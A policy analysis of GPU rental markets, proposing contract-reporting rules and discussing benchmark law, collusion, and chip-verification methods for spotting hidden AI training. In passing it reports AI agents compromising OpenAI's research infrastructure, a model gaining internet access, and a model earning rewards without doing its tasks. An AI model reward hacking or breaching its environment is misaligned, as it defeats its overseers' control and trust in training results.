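An index normally counts as significant when at least €50 billion of financial products in the EU refer to it. EU publishers can also opt in above €20 billion, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). The threshold is much lower for commodity benchmarks that use data from contributors that financial regulators do not supervise. The law applies to such a benchmark once the average value of financial products tied to it exceeds €200 million over 12 months, according to the European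 Parliament's summary. At $3.00 per GPU-hour, €200 million would equal roughly 100,000 contracts of CME's planned size.

The lower threshold may not apply to compute, because EU financial rules define a commodity as a good that can be delivered, and renting a GPU looks more like a service. Prices that anyone can collect from a website also may not count as contributions. An index of private contracts, such as Compute Desk's, is more likely to depend on contributed data than one built from prices that CF Benchmarks collects through providers' APIs.

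Compute Desk's indices are the most urgent case because futures based on them already trade in Cyprus, an EU member state. But trading only began in December 2026, so the contracts have probably not reached either threshold.

When the UK left the EU, it kept the earlier, broader version of the EU's benchmark law. That version can cover even a small index if financial products on a UK trading venue use it. In December 2025, the UK Treasury proposed limiting the law to benchmarks that the Treasury designates. CF Benchmarks, based in London, is already authorised in the UK as a benchmark publisher, but its compute index is still a draft. Probably no compute index is fully regulated under EU or UK benchmark law yet.

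The US has no general benchmark law, but the CFTC can punish false reports that affect the price of a commodity, as it did with LIBOR and natural gas. US law treats a service as a commodity if futures on it are traded, so this power should be easier to apply to GPU-hours than the EU rules are.

### A reporting standard for compute

Experience with natural gas suggests that voluntary reporting would leave large gaps, so large compute sellers should have to report. A reasonable threshold would be 10,000 H100-equivalents available for rent, counting affiliated companies together so that an owner could not avoid reporting by splitting its business. A company at the threshold would earn about $260 million a year if it rented out all its GPUs year-round at $3.00 per GPU-hour. For new data centres, the regulator could use planned capacity, as USDA does for new plants.

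Customers that rent at least 10,000 H100-equivalents should also report their side of each contract. The regulator could then match the two records, and a seller would need a customer's help to report a fake rental. Companies that use their own chips would report the number of chips but no price.

Each contract report would need these fields:

| Field | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
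| Chip | Model, memory and number | In November 2026, a B200 cost more than twice as much to rent as an H100 |
| Network | Connection speed and the largest group of connected chips | Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly |
| Term | Start date, length, and rights to renew or cancel | Spot capacity can cost half as much as on-demand rental |
| Region | Location of the chips | Export controls and power shortages affect local prices |
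| Price | Hourly rate, prepayment, discounts and credits | The hourly rate alone can understate the cost |
| Extra services | Storage, software and technical support | A higher price may include more than the chips |
| Links between the parties | Shared ownership, loans, investments and promises to rent the chips back | Related companies can agree an artificial price |

Two contracts with the same hourly rate could differ by 6% in real cost if one is prepaid and the other is paid monthly. For a renter who borrows at 12% a year, paying upfront for a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour is equivalent to paying about $2.49 per GPU-hour in monthly instalments.

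The regulator should exclude rentals between affiliates from price averages but count those GPUs in its totals. Other ties between companies require more judgement. If a chipmaker owns 5% of a cloud company and rents GPUs from it, the price may still be fair, so the regulator could calculate the average with and without such deals.

Companies would report new and amended contracts within a week, and report each month how many chips they had rented out, used themselves or left idle. The regulator would see the reports immediately, but publish monthly averages and totals a month later. Individual reports would stay confidential because publishing LIBOR submissions immediately gave Barclays a reason to lie about its borrowing costs.

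Staff outside sales and trading should prepare the reports, and an independent auditor should check them every year. The regulator could also compare a sample of the reports with invoices and bank payments, and use electricity records to check the number of chips.

Penalties have to be larger than the expected profit from lying:

minimum fine = profit from a false report ÷ chance of detection

In the earlier futures example, manipulation was worth $164.25 per contract, so a trader with 10,000 contracts would gain about $1.6 million. If the regulator caught one false report in five, the fine would have to exceed $8.2 million to deter this, which is more than Dynegy paid. Companies that promptly correct honest mistakes should not be fined, since fear of being punished for them may have discouraged gas companies from reporting.

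### Testing the standard with four large sellers

Confidentiality is hardest to protect in a market with very few sellers. Suppose four companies, A to D, rent out all the chips in a country, and each reports regularly for the products it sells. USDA's test would allow three of the averages below. A stricter rule would also require that the two largest sellers together provide no more than 85% of the data.

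| Average to publish | A | B | C | D | USDA's test | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips and contract lengths | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | Passes | Passes |
| H100, one year | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | Passes | Passes |
| H200, one year | 68% | 31% | 1% | – | Passes | Fails |
| B200, one year | 75% | 15% | 10% | – | Fails | Fails |
| B200, one year, one region | 60% | 40% | – | – | Fails | Fails |

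The H200 average shows why the extra condition is useful. Suppose the average is $3.10 and B charges $3.40. If B also knows the market shares, it can subtract its own contracts from the average. B can then work out that A charges between $2.94 and $2.98, even if C's price could be anywhere from $2 to $5.

The standard would therefore work for broad averages but not for some of the newest chips, which may interest a government most. The regulator would still have the underlying contracts. It could publish an average of each chip's price change, using fixed weights so that a change in the mix of chips would not affect the result.

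The regulator would also have to check whether published figures could be combined to reveal a withheld one. If it published a national total and the totals for every region except one, anyone could calculate the missing total by subtraction.

### What would differ for data licences

Developers should report data licences, because there are only a few large developers and thousands of copyright owners. The duty could apply to developers that spend more than $10 million a year on data. They would report each contract worth at least $100,000 separately and give a total for the rest.

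Some fields could stay the same, but a data licence has no equivalent of a chip or network and needs details that compute contracts do not.

| Compute contract | Data licence |
|---|---|
| Chip model and number | Type of content, and its amount in tokens, images or hours |
| Network | Not needed |
| Term | Length, and whether the developer can keep using a trained model afterwards |
| Region of the chips | Countries where the licence applies |
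| Hourly rate and prepayment | Fixed fees, payments per use, credits and any share of revenue |
| Extra services | Rights to display the content or receive updates |
| Links between the parties | The same |
| Not needed | Whether the licence is exclusive, and whether it settles past legal claims |

Reports on licences would have to include whether the licence settles past claims, because otherwise a payment like Anthropic's could be averaged with ordinary licence fees. For data written to order, developers would report the hours of work, the qualifications required and the amounts paid to the recruiter and the worker.

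Developers should list the rights they receive but not split a single fee among them. Any split between training and display rights would be largely arbitrary, and a company could choose one that helped it in a lawsuit. If there are enough similar contracts, the regulator could instead compare licences that include display rights with those that do not. Otherwise, it should publish only total spending and price ranges.

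The confidentiality test also has to cover buyers. If one developer licensed articles from 50 newspapers, the average fee would pass a test that covered only sellers, but it would reveal what that developer paid. Requiring at least three buyers and three sellers, with a limit on each one's share of the total, would prevent this. A one-year delay in publication may also be necessary because there are so few large deals.

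These contracts would supply the prices that the EU and California disclosure laws leave out. The regulator could also compare developers' public summaries with their reports to look for missing licences.

### Cost and trade secrets

FERC estimates that its annual gas form takes 20 hours to complete and costs $2,060 per respondent, or about $1.4 million for all 671 respondents. Weekly compute reports would require more work from each company. If 50 companies each spent five hours a week on them at FERC's rate of $103 an hour, the total would be about $1.3 million a year, or about $27,000 per company. That is 0.01% of the revenue of a seller at the proposed threshold. Audits and new software would add to this, but cost is unlikely to be the main objection.

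Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a large reservation can reveal a developer's plans. If competitors learned that a developer had reserved 100,000 of the newest chips starting in March, they could estimate when it might begin a major training run. Even a monthly total could reveal such a contract if the contract were much larger than all the others. Applying the confidentiality test to renters as well as sellers would help, as would spreading very large contracts over several months in the published figures.

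A government database of contracts would also be a target for spies. The regulator could reduce the damage from a leak by storing customers' names separately from the other details and limiting who could match the two. Some risk would remain, so a government should collect only information it has a clear plan to use.

### Could published prices help sellers collude?

Reporting rules could also lead to higher prices. If sellers secretly agree to charge $3.00 per GPU-hour, each can profit by offering a large customer a discount. Such agreements often fail because sellers cannot tell who is cheating. If a regulator published every contract, the other sellers would soon see if one charged $2.00, and could punish it by cutting their own prices.

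Publishing company prices may weaken competition. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Prices instead rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the companies avoid competing on price.

Averages make it harder for colluding sellers to detect when one of them undercuts the others. If one seller gave a $1.00 discount on 5% of the market's GPU-hours, a monthly average would fall by only $0.05, which could easily have another cause. Publishing the average a month later would also delay retaliation. But sellers could still use the average as a target without an explicit agreement.

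Until 2023, US competition authorities normally accepted a survey of health care prices or wages if an independent organisation ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and none accounted for more than 25% of any figure. They withdrew this guidance partly because they considered it too permissive. A market with four sellers could not have met even the five-company minimum, so a one-month delay and a minimum of three reporting companies would be risky where four companies dominate.

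Publication also has benefits, mainly for small renters. Like small publishers, they see few contracts besides their own. The benefits are greatest when there are many sellers, because sellers then find it harder to collude and small renters have more alternatives.

A regulator can collect data without publishing all of it immediately. In a market with four sellers, it could publish the number of GPUs rented but keep current prices confidential, then publish average prices a year later. The government could still detect a shortage immediately. But outsiders would have to trust its account of current prices, so a separate public auditor should be able to check the calculations.

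### Agencies that could already require reports

Several agencies have powers to collect some of this information, though none was created to monitor compute.

| Agency | Existing power | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can order companies to submit special reports about their business | Better suited to occasional studies than weekly data |
| US Commerce Department | Can require answers to defence-industry surveys and attach reporting conditions to export licences | Surveys depend on a law that Congress has to renew, and licences cover only exports |
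| US Census Bureau | Can require businesses to answer economic surveys | Can use individual answers only for statistics |
| CFTC | Can demand records from futures exchanges and traders | Has no general power to make cloud companies report every rental |
| European Commission | Can demand information in competition inquiries and from AI developers under the AI Act | Each request needs a purpose within the relevant law |
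| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Can compel companies to provide evidence in market investigations | The power is tied to a particular investigation |

The Federal Trade Commission could start collecting data soonest. It can order companies to file special reports, and in 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. A similar order could cover a year of GPU rentals and data licences. The results would show which contract fields explain most of the differences in price, and the government could leave the others out of a permanent system.

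The CFTC could get data on the companies behind futures indices sooner if it required the information-sharing arrangements from its 2026 request for comment before approving compute futures.

Regular reporting by every large seller would probably require a new law, as it did for livestock. Lawmakers should not give it a short expiry date. USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2008) notes that the department's authority lapsed in September 2005 and that Congress did not renew it until October 2006. A year-long lapse in compute reporting from October 2025 would have cut off the government's data just before rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by 38%.

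## What market indicators miss about AI development

A government could overlook the training of a powerful new model even if every large seller and renter of compute reported its contracts honestly and the figures for rents and chip numbers were accurate. A small training run does not stand out from ordinary market movements, and a large one may use chips that the developer already controls.

### How small a training run is

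An H100's rated speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second for the arithmetic used in training, but chips lose much of that waiting for data. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one GPU-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (1.44 × 10^18)

The table applies this to two runs. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025.

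| | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 6.9 million | 347 million |
| Rent at $2.50 an hour | $17 million | $868 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,200 | 161,000 |
| Share of the world's AI compute | 0.02% | 1% |

The smaller run already matters legally, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But it would barely affect rents. In the earlier supply-and-demand example, renters used 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour. If they wanted another 3,200, the price would rise by about six cents, or 3%. The real rental market is probably many times larger, which would make the rise smaller. For comparison, the H100 transaction index that EconoTimes reported in October 2026 had risen by 4.6% in a month.

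The larger run would need more GPUs than that example market contains, but a leading developer would not rent them by the hour. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It could start the run by reassigning 9% of them. If it had reserved those chips years earlier, it would sign no new contract when training began, and a company that owned its chips would pay no rental price. Even at market rates, the run would cost less than 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

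Market data could show a developer acquiring the computing capacity for a training run, perhaps a year or two before the run. A government could then learn which companies are able to train such a model, but not which of them are doing it or when.

### Why hardware data cannot separate training from serving users

Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If the company moved a tenth of its chips from inference to training, it could complete the 5 × 10^26 run in about 12 weeks without buying new ones, and its electricity use might hardly change.

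Research and development also includes much more than training new models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. An estimate of a company's research compute is therefore an upper limit on the compute used in its largest training run, which may have used far less.

The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Producing those attempts can take much of the compute and uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Developers also run their models as research assistants. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at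 the prices customers pay. An outsider who counted all inference as serving customers would miss this part of AI development.

An observer who measures AI progress by counting GPU-hours would include compute that goes to making models safer or is wasted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview, after the model started finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly.

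### How better algorithms change what compute can do

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates this efficiency gain at roughly two- to sixfold a year. It also reports that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the two effects multiply, the effective compute behind the largest models grows 10- to 30-fold a year, but hardware data can show only the fivefold growth in physical compute.

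The size of the algorithmic gain is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the capabilities of earlier ones using less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there were few models to compare.

Even at the lower estimates, a fixed threshold would soon be outdated. The table shows how much compute it would take in two years to match a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today.

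| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 40,000 |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,500 |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^24 | 1,600 |

In the last row, the run falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to follow many more companies and look for runs that are much harder to see in market data.

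A regulator also cannot safely apply one rate of progress to every developer, because large developers may gain much more than small ones from the same idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of language model, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. At a very small scale, equivalent to training a Transformer with 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight. At the scale of leading models in 2023, it estimated a total reduction by a factor of about 3,360.

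Efficiency gains came unevenly. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the measured improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future progress is similar, efficiency could improve slowly for years and then jump. Such a jump might not show up in GPU rental prices, since developers would need fewer GPUs for each model but might train more models.

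### Did the training pauses of 2026 affect rents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between July and September 2026. If compute rents follow AI development closely, they should have fallen when two of the largest developers cut back.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and RL compute fell sharply. As part of its response, it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it placed stricter security rules on an upcoming model, Astra, which might have had critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August.

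Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains unreleased models, for "several weeks". Most of its RL had resumed by 31 August. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the pause's length as 11 days, so it began around 20 September.

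The companies did not give exact dates for every pause, and the available prices do not cover exactly the same weeks. The table shows the closest matches.

| Period | Training pauses | Change in rents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July to 17 August | OpenAI's first pause and the start of the Astra restrictions; probably part of Anthropic's pause | B200 down 13%, H200 unchanged (Ornn) |
| About 7 August to 7 September | Astra restrictions; probably most of Anthropic's pause | H100 up 22% (Ornn) |
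| 16 September to 16 October | OpenAI's second pause | H100 up 4.6% (unnamed transaction index) |

Only the B200's price moved in the expected direction. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) puts it at $6.17 on 17 August and the H200's at $4.99. Developers probably prefer newer chips for their most advanced models, so a pause might free B200s while leaving H200 rents unchanged, but such explanations are easy to construct after a price has fallen. 정 reported that the B200 had recovered to $6.75 by 7 September, when much of the training had resumed.

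But the H200's price fell to $4.56 over the same three weeks, and the H100's rose while some of the restrictions were still in force. The B200's price is also volatile when there is no pause. finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that the B200's price on Ornn fell by 31% between 30 May and 21 June, from $6.11 to $4.22. The article attributes much of that fall to companies limiting their AI spending after costs rose. Armani's figures imply that the price had risen to about $7.10 by 20 July. A fall of 13% over four weeks is small compared with these swings.

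Financial trouble could also explain the fall. Armani reports that South Korea's main share index, which is more than half SK Hynix and Samsung, lost a record 33% in July. An AI investment fund had to sell most of its shares. Customers who depended on investors' money may have rented fewer GPUs as a result.

The September pause is an even weaker test, because it covered only 11 of the 30 days in the index's monthly change. Chinese rental prices add little evidence. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* reports that one regional H100 price rose 1.2% in the week to 24 September, while most other prices it tracked stayed the same. OpenAI's pause had begun only a few days earlier, and there's no strong reason to expect it to affect long-term rents in China.

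Unchanged rents would not have shown that training continued. A developer with a reserved contract pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, and it may be unable or unwilling to rent them out for two weeks. It can also use them for other work. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI's allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the RL workloads it analysed. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, implying that total use in these workloads fell by only about 2%.

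A better test would use daily prices and volumes, compare the chips involved in the paused work with similar chips elsewhere, and estimate in advance how far prices should move. But a regulator with access to OpenAI's allocation records could have checked the pause directly within days.

### What happens when a rule depends on a price

Companies may change their behaviour once an indicator has legal consequences. Suppose a government lets cloud companies rent AI chips to foreign customers without a licence while the monthly average of an H100 index is below $3.50, because a low price suggests that domestic customers have enough. Above $3.50, every foreign contract needs one.

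The index is at $3.60. A provider with 25% of the weight could reduce its posted price from $3.60 to $3.19 for the month, which would bring the index just below the limit:

0.25 × $3.19 + 0.75 × $3.60 = $3.4975

If the provider rents out 1,000 GPUs at the posted price, this costs it about $300,000. It would still gain overall if its foreign contracts earned it $2 million that month. It could avoid most of the loss by charging separately for storage, at 41 cents an hour.

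Domestic renters might want the opposite result. If the index relied on a survey, they could overstate what they pay, hoping the licence requirement would keep more chips in the country.

A price trigger can also cause problems even when nobody lies. As the index approaches $3.50, foreign customers have a reason to sign contracts before the licence requirement begins. Their extra demand raises the price and can set off the requirement early. Once it applies, foreign demand falls, and if the index then drops below $3.50, the requirement ends. By then, the index reflects the rule as well as the scarcity of chips.

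Physical thresholds create similar incentives. When Texas stopped allowing data centres of 75 MW or more to start up, a developer with a 100 MW project had a reason to split it in two. Compute can move between uses even when nobody is trying to avoid a rule. OpenAI concluded from its own restrictions on Astra that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

Using a median and averaging over time, as suggested earlier for rental indices, would also help here. The government could also introduce the restriction in stages, or let the price trigger a review instead of an automatic licence requirement. But a review would make the outcome harder for companies to predict and give them more opportunity to lobby the officials who decide.

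### What inspections and chip-based checks add

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement generally treat market data as one source among several. Wasil and colleagues (2024) list ten verification methods, five of which need little or no co-operation from the country under suspicion: customs data, energy monitoring, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and remote sensing, such as satellite images.

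Financial intelligence, which traces payments to chip suppliers or builders, can fill some of the gaps in customs and electricity records. A data centre with its own gas turbines may be missing from grid records, but investigators may still be able to trace the payment for the turbines. A government that makes its own chips and pays for everything from a secret budget would leave much less evidence in any of these records.

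None of the three methods can show what a chip is computing. Wasil and colleagues therefore add inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. They also add two methods that rely on the chips themselves: tracking their location and having them report on their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a "chain of custody", in which companies document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Inspectors could compare these records with factory inventories.

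*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that power use, heat and network traffic give only "some clues" about a data centre's operations. To be reasonably sure that nobody is running prohibited AI work, it would probably combine tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. Its draft agreement would also allow an international body to disable chips remotely if the body could not verify compliance. Governments may be reluctant to give anyone that power over hardware that also runs hospitals, banks or military systems.

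Some less drastic checks may be possible sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines ways to find out whether exported chips are still where they should be:

| Method | How it works | How established it is | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and check which chips are present | Established | Invasive |
| Video inspection | Inspectors view the data centre remotely | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
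| Random return requests | The owner has to return selected chips at short notice | New | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by response time | Trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies | New | Not invasive |

Random return requests can expose secret chip sales even with a small sample. Suppose an owner should have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000. If an exporter asks the owner to return 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that the owner still has all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The request would therefore expose the sale about 96% of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, it would do so about 26% of the time.

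The location check works because a signal cannot travel faster than light. If a reply takes *t* seconds to arrive after a server sends its request, then:

maximum distance = speed of light × *t* ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km of the server, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, more than 2,000 km away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secure way to identify itself, or another chip nearby could answer in its place.

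These methods can detect problems, but the paper notes that they are not designed to enforce compliance on their own. A location check has the same limitation as a customs record, since a chip in the right place can still train a prohibited model.

### Using weak indicators to direct inspections

Even if these objections hold, an indicator too weak to identify a training run can still help inspectors choose where to look. How much it helps depends on how rare hidden build-ups are and how often the indicator is wrong.

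Suppose a government monitors 10,000 cases, each perhaps covering one company's activity in one region over a year. In 1% of them, somebody is hiding a large build-up of compute. An alarm that combines import, electricity and financial data sounds in 70% of those cases, but also in 10% of the others.

There are 100 hidden build-ups, and the alarm catches 70 of them. It also sounds in 990 of the 9,900 innocent cases. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

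70 ÷ (70 + 990) = 6.6%, or about 7%

The indicator detects 70% of build-ups, but only about 7% of its alarms would be right, so an official who confused the two figures would overestimate an alarm's reliability tenfold. An alarm would justify asking a company questions but not penalizing it, because about 93% of the companies penalized would be innocent. The alarm is still valuable, since an inspector who follows it is more than six times as likely to find a build-up as one who picks cases at random.

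The government could wait for a second or third alarm before sending inspectors. The table assumes that each later alarm is as accurate as the first and that the alarms' errors are independent.

| Alarms required | Real build-ups found | False alarms | Share that are real | Build-ups missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 990 | 7% | 30 |
| Two | 49 | 99 | 33% | 51 |
| Three | 34 | 10 | 78% | 66 |

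Requiring more alarms greatly reduces the number of innocent companies under suspicion, but it also misses most of the build-ups. The improvement depends heavily on the alarms being independent, and market indicators often aren't. A legitimate new data centre increases chip imports, electricity use and borrowing together, so it could easily set off all three alarms. If the second alarm went off in half of the innocent cases that had set off the first, 495 false alarms would remain, and only 9% of the flagged cases would be real build-ups.

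A government can limit the burden of false alarms by first asking a company that triggers one for its chip inventory and electricity bills, which most honest companies could provide quickly. It could then send inspectors to companies whose answers did not match their suppliers' records. It could also visit a few randomly chosen companies that had triggered no alarm. Otherwise, it would never learn about the 30 build-ups that its alarm had missed, or whether the assumed 70% was correct.
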